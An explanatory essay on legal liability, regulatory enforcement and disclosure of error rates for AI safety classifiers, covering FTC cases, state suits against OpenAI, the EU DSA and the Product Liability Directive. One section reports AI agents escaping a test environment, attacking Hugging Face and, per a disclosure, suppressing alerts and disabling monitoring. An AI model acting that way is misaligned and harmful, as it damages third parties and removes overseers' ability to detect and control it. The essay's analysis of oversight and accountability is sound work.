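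Geist argues that a company should be judged on its processes and on whether it followed them. Courts consider this, but they don't treat a company's own policy as the legal standard. If they did, a company could protect itself by writing a policy that almost never required it to act. Even if OpenAI shows that its reviewers applied the June 2025 criterion faithfully, the families can still argue that the criterion was unreasonable.

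Breaking the policy hurts the company more, though it doesn't settle the case either. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which concerned a collision with a police car answering an emergency call, California's highest court ruled that a jury could consider the police department's own safety rules as evidence of what due care required. If a chatbot company required staff to read every flag above 0.8 and they left one unread, that rule could be used against it in the same way. The company could reply that its policy required more than reasonable care does. Jurors should take that reply seriously, because companies will write vague policies if they are held liable whenever they fall short of an ambitious one.

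Breaking a statute has a stronger effect. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law and the breach injured someone the law was meant to protect, in a way the law was meant to prevent. The defendant can rebut this by proving that it did what a sensible person who wanted to obey the law would have done. If AB 1988 applied and a company let a chatbot continue after a second crisis expression, the user's family would start with that presumption in their favour.

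Obeying a statute usually helps a company less than breaking it hurts, because courts treat most safety laws as minimum standards. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, leaves an operator's duties under other laws in place. But courts sometimes accept the legal minimum as sufficient. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child became severely ill after his mother, who read only Spanish, gave him aspirin with a warning in English. California's highest court ruled that the manufacturer did not have to print the warning in Spanish, because lawmakers and regulators had considered language and required only English. A company would have a similar argument if a regulator had weighed misses against false alarms and approved a specific error rate.

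Canadian courts take a similar approach, which matters because OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge suits heard in British Columbia. In *Ryan v. Victoria* (1999), a motorcyclist's tyre caught in the gap beside a railway track on a city street. The gap was within regulatory limits, but the Supreme Court of Canada still held the railway companies liable because the rules left them room to choose something safer. Bill C-34 would give companies even more discretion over reporting to police. A company that interrupted a violent conversation, as section 51 would require, but told nobody about it could comply fully with the bill and still have to defend its silence in a negligence suit.

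## How do regulators use scores and accuracy claims against companies?

A regulator can examine a detector's whole record, whereas a family suing over a missed flag has to prove what went wrong in one case. Regulators have accused companies of using a detector carelessly and of misleading customers about a product's accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has brought both kinds of case.

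### Rite Aid's untested alerts

From about 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its stores. Staff built a watchlist, often from blurry security footage or phone pictures, of tens of thousands of people they suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. When the software matched a customer to the list, employees received an alert on a company phone. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

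In 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition software had produced thousands of false matches, and that employees had followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers because of them. Rite Aid had not asked either of its suppliers whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, even though one expressly refused to vouch for it. The company also did not track how many alerts were wrong. It later switched to software with a way to report a "bad match", but did not make sure employees used it.

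Without those records, nobody could calculate a proper error rate, but the alerts showed that something was badly wrong. The FTC said that a single photograph generated more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Even if 50 of those alerts were right, about 94% would have been wrong. A wrongly accused customer would have known of only one alert and could hardly have discovered the pattern. A regulator with a chatbot company's full log could look for similarly implausible patterns, such as one song lyric flagged as suicidal intent in 10,000 accounts.

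Federal law treats a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury. This test is close to Learned Hand's calculation in *Carroll Towing*. Rite Aid's customers could not avoid the system because the company did not tell them about it.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had no reasonable basis for believing any given alert but told staff to act on the alerts. It did not have to prove how often they were wrong. A chatbot company that closed accounts or called the police because of flags it had never checked could face the same charge. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, which an overall error rate could have hidden.

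In its settlement, Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Before it uses any other automated biometric security system, it must have solid proof that the system is accurate. It must also monitor the system, tell people when it acts against them because of a result, answer their complaints in writing, and shut the system down if it can't control the risks.

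Most of these conditions would suit a classifier whose flags can lead to a police visit. Banning a self-harm classifier would make little sense, because distressed users would lose whatever protection it gives them.

### Workado's 98% claim

Workado sold a detector that it said could tell human writing from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had made the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on abstracts of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

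The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text, but Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose. The students' best accuracy on that kind of text was 74.5%, and Workado did no testing of its own on it.

The FTC's April 2025 press release gave a more striking number, putting the detector's accuracy on general text at 53% and comparing it to a coin toss. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that the model caught, which is its sensitivity, not its accuracy. A coin would also flag half of all human writing, and this model probably flagged far less. If both figures come from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of about 13, compared with 1 for a coin.

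Workado's claim was still badly wrong, since 74.5% is far below 98.3%. But anyone who quotes the press release in a later case will quote the wrong measure. For example, a student accused of using AI might cite the release to argue that the detector's flags mean nothing.

Under the FTC's substantiation doctrine, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about a product before making it. The FTC therefore did not have to prove the true accuracy of Workado's detector. Workado would have broken the law even if the detector had later turned out to be 98% accurate on marketing copy.

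The FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep that evidence and, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. The published terms include no fine for the original advertising, but each breach of the order could cost Workado up to $53,088.

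Regulators could use the same approach to test the "up to 99.8% accuracy" that the Raine complaint attributes to OpenAI. If OpenAI did publish that figure, a regulator could ask whether the company had adequate test results at the time.

### An error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading output from an AI. Four major Texas hospitals gave the company patient data.

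In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces and called the company's error figures "likely inaccurate", Healthcare Dive reports. Pieces paid nothing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its error rate is correct.

The evidence that this claim was false is weaker than in Workado's case, because the published accounts contain no competing measurement. But the claim would have been very hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. The result would also depend on which errors the reviewers considered severe.

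According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces must, for five years, define any accuracy figure it advertises and disclose how it calculated the figure, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about its products' known limitations and possible misuses.

### The state suits over ChatGPT's safety

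The suits that eight states filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026 are also mainly about misleading claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and violence, easily bypassed guardrails, and insufficient testing before model releases. The summary of these allegations includes no flag counts, classifier scores or error rates, so the suits do not appear to rest on moderation data as the Raine complaint does. The eight complaints also share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one argument than to eight independent ones.

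Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it had suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*). Texas alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Neither account mentions scores, though Florida's case could depend on them if the allegedly suppressed warnings included test results. The Florida suit spent part of the summer in federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

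A claim that a product is "safe" is harder to disprove than a claim that it is "98% accurate". Courts often dismiss vague praise as puffery, a boast that no sensible customer would rely on, so the states will probably need something more specific, such as the self-harm test scores in the Raine complaint. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored much higher on OpenAI's single-prompt tests than in longer conversations. If OpenAI promoted the higher figure to parents while knowing the lower one, a state could argue, as the FTC did against Workado, that the figure came from the wrong conditions.

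### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The case involves monitoring of OpenAI's own agents rather than its users, but it raises the same questions about missed signs and unread alerts.

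The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If staff ignored an alert, they had notice, but if the monitoring never produced one, the fault lies in the detector. The difference could matter legally because in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a public nuisance case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the hazard. That case concerned how companies promoted a product, so a court might not apply the same requirement here.

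The complaint's introduction does not separate the two failings and cites no monitoring scores. OpenAI's August technical report suggests that both occurred. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

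The most prominent number in the introduction is the "over 80 times" that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents during testing. This is good evidence that the July attack was not a freak event, but much weaker evidence about the quality of OpenAI's monitoring. That quality depends on how many of the incidents the company detected itself and how quickly, and the count would not include incidents that nobody noticed.

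An AI-assisted summary, Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), reports that the full complaint counts roughly 17,600 hostile actions by about 700 agents. If that is right, bad luck can't explain why OpenAI failed to notice. Even a monitor that caught only one action in 1,000, with independent errors, would have about a 1 in 44 million chance of missing all 17,600. Far more likely, nobody was monitoring those agents, the monitor had a blind spot covering everything they did, or it raised alerts that nobody read. OpenAI's internal records should show which of these happened.

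OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, pointing to competitors with the same problem is a weak defence, though it may help OpenAI show how hard the problem is to solve.

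The reports show some openness, but the state can also use them as evidence. Boone notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure limits what any of the company's agent-monitoring logs can prove, because an absence of alerts means little if the agents could turn off the monitor.

### Demanding the records

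Companies may publish less if they see prosecutors quoting their voluntary reports. Regulators can partly make up for this by demanding documents before they sue. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court allowed the FTC to require information from companies just to satisfy itself that they were obeying the law. The Raines, by contrast, had to sue before asking for OpenAI's logs.

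Several states used such powers after the Hugging Face attack. In early August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California served a subpoena at the end of September.

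These demands don't always produce useful records. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered California's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, and now that he has sued, he can also use ordinary discovery.

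### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission can go further and test a model itself. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Commission can also demand documents and fine a company that gives misleading answers. By running its own tests, it could avoid relying on a company's figures, or on students' figures as the FTC did with Workado.

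By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Both had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It does not appear to have opened them by December 5. As reported, the inquiries concern the containment of agents, not the accuracy of the classifiers that read users' messages.

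The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test loses its protection once an agent reaches the public internet. The companies could reply that the exception for real-world testing is meant for planned trials, not accidents.

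### What a regulator must prove

In most US civil enforcement cases, a regulator must meet the same standard of proof as a family suing a company, but it often has less to prove. The Tumbler Ridge families have to show that a call to the police would probably have prevented the shooting, while a state that sues OpenAI over false safety claims generally has to show only that the claims were likely to mislead people.

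Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, but the attorney general need not show that anyone did. Only public prosecutors can seek penalties under the law. In the Hugging Face case, these are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total depends heavily on what the judge counts as one violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on a count of individual communications.

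The Supreme Court of California ruled in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that a judge, not a jury, decides such a case. Judges are also prone to hindsight bias, but a regulator's case usually concerns a policy that affected everyone, so false alarms are more likely to get attention. The harm in Rite Aid's case came entirely from false alarms, whereas the families suing OpenAI say it failed to protect people.

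To issue a complaint, the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, so a complaint is an allegation rather than a finding. Because Rite Aid, Workado and Pieces all settled, no court tested the evidence about their error rates.

### How courts review a regulator's technical findings

A company that loses in the FTC's own administrative process can appeal to a federal court. The court must accept the FTC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, even if the judges would have weighed that evidence differently. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court largely upheld the agency's view that a juice company's studies did not support its health claims. If the FTC and a chatbot company disagreed about which of two reasonable tests better represented real conversations, the company would find it hard to reopen that question on appeal. But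 a finding based on a plain confusion of sensitivity with accuracy, like the one in the Workado press release, should not survive appeal.

A state attorney general who sues gets no such deference. In the Hugging Face case, Bonta is a party, and the judge will weigh his experts against OpenAI's.

The EU's courts can fully reconsider the amount of a fine, but they are more cautious about reviewing complex technical judgements. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusions. A company that disputed the Commission's test of its model would therefore have a stronger case if it showed that the test prompts were unrepresentative than if it offered a rival test with a better result.

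## Who must disclose error rates, and to whom?

No American or European law clearly requires a chatbot company to publish how often its self-harm classifier errs at the threshold it uses. How much a company must disclose depends on who is asking. The public gets a few summary figures, and regulators can get more about some kinds of systems. An opponent in a lawsuit can get the most, but must usually keep it confidential.

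### Reports to the public

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes online services report at least once a year on how they moderate content. Article 15 requires services that use automated tools to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The Act doesn't define accuracy, so companies at first chose their own measures. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's disclosures, documents several labels with different meanings, including "automation overturn rate". This rate measures how many automated decisions a platform reversed, typically after an appeal.

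The share of decisions reversed on appeal is a poor measure of the share that were wrong. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. One in ten of the wronged users appeals, and the platform reverses half of those removals. It can then report 5,000 errors, a rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 10%. It could lower the reported rate further just by rejecting more appeals.

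Dividing reversals by the number of appeals can overstate the error rate. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through their internal systems, according to the European Commission. The error rate across all decisions could be lower, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

Reversals still give a minimum error rate. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that if a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals, at least 4.7% were wrong, regardless of who chose to appeal, assuming the reversals corrected real mistakes and were not goodwill gestures. A platform that had promised an error rate of 3% would have broken its promise. But the DSA doesn't require platforms to promise an error rate, so there is no target to compare the reversals with. The three work at Meta, which owns Facebook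 and Instagram, and they did not test the idea on real data.

Since July 2025, companies have also had to report on misses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a template that asks for accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were right) and recall (the share of violating content that the system caught). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results, for the second half of 2025. These are some of them:

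| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's automated tools missed nearly half of the violating content, but their accuracy still rounds to 100%, because almost everything people post is harmless.

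YouTube's recall is stranger, since it means the tools caught about 1 in 670 violating items. Perhaps YouTube counted only removals that no person had checked, but readers can't tell from the number alone.

A platform can't calculate recall only from the posts it removed, because it also has to find the ones it missed. The template requires companies to describe their method but doesn't prescribe one, so Facebook's 52% and TikTok's 93.8% may not be comparable. Readers can learn little from these overall figures about any one kind of harm, such as self-harm.

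The largest platforms must break the figures down by official EU language. Of the eight that Trujillo and colleagues examined, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which doesn't separate the languages in a multilingual country like Belgium.

Even one company's figures can differ a good deal. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts the precision of all Meta's removals worldwide at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, compared with 96% and 97% for the automated tools in the table. Both sets of figures could be correct, because they cover different removals. In court, opposing sides could cite Meta's Facebook figures to claim either 96% precision or an error rate of about one in ten.

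Some companies argue that error rates don't apply to them. The Irish mobile network 48 uses automated tools to flag posts on its customer forum and reports no error rate, on the grounds that people make the final decision. But reviewers can correct only false flags, because they never see the posts the tool missed. A chatbot company that made the same argument would not disclose how often its classifier missed messages it should have flagged, which is the error that matters most to the families now suing.

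### What chatbot companies have reported

OpenAI's DSA report for 2024 has a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", but it gives no error rate. It reports that a new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one on area under the precision-recall curve, without giving either model's score.

In the report, OpenAI wrote that it applies "a specially trained version" of its public Moderation API to shared ChatGPT conversations, among other things. This matters for the Raine case because, if OpenAI also used a special version on private conversations, a family that re-scored old chats with the public model might get different scores from the ones OpenAI's systems produced at the time.

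The DSA may not cover the classifiers that matter most in these lawsuits. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that its classifiers monitor conversations with Claude in real time, but its data cover only the parts of the service that fall within the Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, by contrast, lists ChatGPT itself among the services covered by the company's 2025 report. The figures are in the Commission's templates rather than the letter.

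OpenAI will soon have to report more. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, which brings it under the Act's strictest rules. The company has four months to comply, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Services with this designation report twice a year and by language. It is less clear how far the new duties apply to a private conversation in which ChatGPT never searches the web.

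### Regulators and business customers

The EU's AI Act has stricter accuracy rules, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Articles 13 and 15, the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Where appropriate, the provider must also describe how well the system works for particular groups of people. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can ask providers for them.

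These duties have not started. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that a July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028.

A chatbot company's own self-harm classifier probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because Annex III doesn't list that use. Annex III does list some police tools, as well as systems that set priorities for emergency services, so a similar classifier might qualify if an emergency service used it to decide which reports to answer first.

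A six-month retention period may also be too short. The Raines sued on August 26, 2025. A company that deleted each log after six months would by then have lost every flag from before late February, including the December flags that the family uses to show a rise in flags.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, roughly those that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal messages and publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will put the data online. The report must include the number of times the chatbot referred users to a crisis service, but it need not include error rates.

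A count of referrals shows how often a classifier fired but little about how well it works. If each flag led to a referral, lowering the invented classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 would nearly quadruple the count but raise the number of real cases caught only from 5 to 8. The law does require operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods". The state could reasonably ask for validation results as proof of that, but the law doesn't state this explicitly.

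### Discovery in American courts

Federal rules limit discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, and state rules are broadly similar. The family of the man who sent the Tuesday message could ask for his scores and flags, any reviewers' notes, and the company's test results for that version of the classifier. A court would probably reject a demand for every other user's conversations as disproportionate.

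If disclosure would reveal trade secrets, the judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the documents, much as the New Jersey judges did with TrueAllele's code. The judge can treat the disputed facts as proved if a company disobeys a disclosure order. If the company destroyed logs to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the logs were unfavourable.

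Under a protective order, one family's lawyers might learn that a detector misses half of suicidal teenagers and be unable to tell parents, regulators or the next family to sue. Coordinating the California suicide cases before one judge should help later plaintiffs there, but it doesn't help the public.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, told reporters on September 21 that OpenAI had refused the province's request for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats (Weichel (2026), *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). "We should all be asking them why," she said. OpenAI responded with a short statement in which it promised to work with governments but did not explain the refusal.

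The company may have had a legitimate reason to refuse. American privacy law, if it applies to chatbots, restricts what a provider may hand over without the user's consent or a legal order, so the refusal is weak evidence that the chats would embarrass the company. The refusal also had little lasting effect, since Judge Corley has now ordered the release of most of the conversations on December 8. People without a lawsuit or a regulator acting for them would have had to accept it.

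### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Many European countries have nothing like American discovery, so claimants there depend heavily on documents they already have. The EU's new Product Liability Directive should change this for products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. Because companies often update chatbots, the two sides may well argue about which release determines whether the old or new rules apply.

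Suppose the Tuesday message came from a user in Germany, the chatbot went on sale in 2027, and his mother is suing. She still has to prove a defect, the harm and a causal link between them. To obtain disclosure under Article 9, she first needs enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The chats on his phone and his medical records might be enough, and she wouldn't need to know whether the company had flagged anything.

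The court would then order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. That should include her son's scores, the threshold, the model version and the classifier's error rates, since nobody can tell from one user's log whether the detector was generally good. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so the company could not simply send her a file with millions of unlabelled numbers. The company can ask for evidence too, such as her son's medical history.

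If the company failed to disclose what the court had ordered, Article 10 would require the court to presume that the chatbot was defective. The company could still try to rebut this. The court must also presume a defect in two other situations:

- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

A single missed message would probably not be an obvious malfunction, because every classifier misses some.

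Even if the court presumed a defect, the mother would still have to address causation. Article 10 presumes a causal link if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. She could argue that self-harm is the typical result when a crisis detector fails. The company would answer that self-harm usually has several causes. Nobody yet knows which argument courts will prefer.

Another presumption applies if the company discloses its logs but technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove. The mother would then only have to show that a defect, a causal link or both were likely. This could help her a great deal, since nobody can fully trace how a neural classifier reaches a score.

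Article 9 of the directive applies only to evidence that the defendant has, so a company that never recorded its classifier's scores has nothing to withhold and may avoid the presumption that follows from withholding. A logging duty would close this gap, but the AI Act's logging duty probably doesn't cover these classifiers.

The directive also covers products, so it fits a faulty detector much better than a manager's decision not to call the police. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sue over carelessness, but the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, as Bauer notes.

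### Objections to disclosure

Companies reasonably worry that disclosure will help people evade their classifiers. Someone who knows that the threshold is 0.7, and who can query the same model, can reword a threat until it scores 0.69. But a company can publish its error rates at a threshold without publishing the threshold. Someone who learns that a detector misses 10% of dangerous users still doesn't know which wording it misses. Publishing results by language is riskier, since people planning violence could switch to Polish if they learned that the detector had a high miss rate in that language. For violence detectors, a regulator could receive those results first and let the company fix the weakness before publishing them.

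Logs also contain other people's private information. A family usually needs the full log for one user and only totals for everyone else, but an expert checking those totals has to read some of the underlying conversations. In a copyright case in New York, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

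A person who describes a family crisis in detail may still be recognisable after their name is removed. For conversations about suicide, I think it would be safer for the court to appoint its own expert, who could read a much smaller sample on the company's premises and report only the results. American judges have this power but seldom use it, whereas court-appointed experts are routine in countries such as Germany.

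The objection that a single number misleads is right about accuracy, as Facebook's 100% figure shows. The remedy is to publish more numbers, though measuring misses takes a lot of work. In a population of one million users, 0.15% of them at risk, the earlier hypothetical detector (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity) would leave 988,665 users unflagged, including 150 who are at risk. A clinician reading unflagged accounts at random would find about one miss in every 6,600. A tester can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from accounts that scored just below the threshold and then correcting for the uneven sampling.

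Social platforms can check for misses more easily because their users report harmful posts. Agarwal and colleagues show that a platform that makes a million removals and then confirms 140,000 misses from user reports can't have a recall above 87.7%. Chatbot companies get far fewer such reports, since usually only the user sees the conversation until after serious harm has occurred.

Someone also has to do the testing. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that New York's rules and guidance on lawyers' use of AI call for error rates that nobody has produced, and even direct legal aid programmes to track their own. He wants computer scientists to build tools that let legal institutions test AI on private data. The same approach would suit safety classifiers. An independent laboratory could keep a secret set of labelled conversations and run each company's classifier on it. This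 would spare families the expense of testing and make it harder for companies to tune their classifiers to the test.

### What a usable disclosure contains

A disclosure that a court, a regulator and a parent could all use would fit on one page. This one is invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Self-harm classifier 3.2, in use March 1 to June 30, 2027 |
| Test | April 2027, on EU users' real conversations, which outside clinicians labelled; 1,000 at-risk users and 20,000 others |
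| At-risk users missed at the threshold in use | 10% |
| Other users flagged at that threshold | 1% |
| Missed, by language | English 8%, Polish 28% |
| Missed, by age | 13 to 17, 19%; adults 9% |
| Flags that a person reviewed | 40% |

The version and dates let a court check whether the figures describe the model that scored the disputed messages. If the model or the threshold changed in May, the company would need to provide a second page.

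The description of the test shows whether the results apply to the person in the case. The company should also explain how the clinicians defined "at risk" and how often they disagreed.

Both error rates have to come from the same threshold. Otherwise, a company could quote the miss rate at a low threshold and the false alarm rate at a high one. With both rates from the same threshold, anyone can combine the two rates with a base rate, as in the earlier examples, to estimate how often a flag is right.

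The overall miss rate is 10%, but the rate among Polish speakers, who make up a tenth of the at-risk users in this test, is 28%. Because the test includes only 100 of them, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 38%, so the company should also publish the number of people in each group. The test might include only ten Polish-speaking teenagers, too few to estimate their miss rate with any precision.

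The share of flags that people review can matter as much as the error rates. This classifier catches 90% of at-risk users, but if reviewers open 40% of its flags at random, they see only 36% of at-risk users. Reviewing the highest scores first would probably reach more of them, so the company should disclose how it chooses which flags to review. It should also disclose the usual delay between a flag and its review, because a review on Saturday would have come too late for the man who wrote the Tuesday message.
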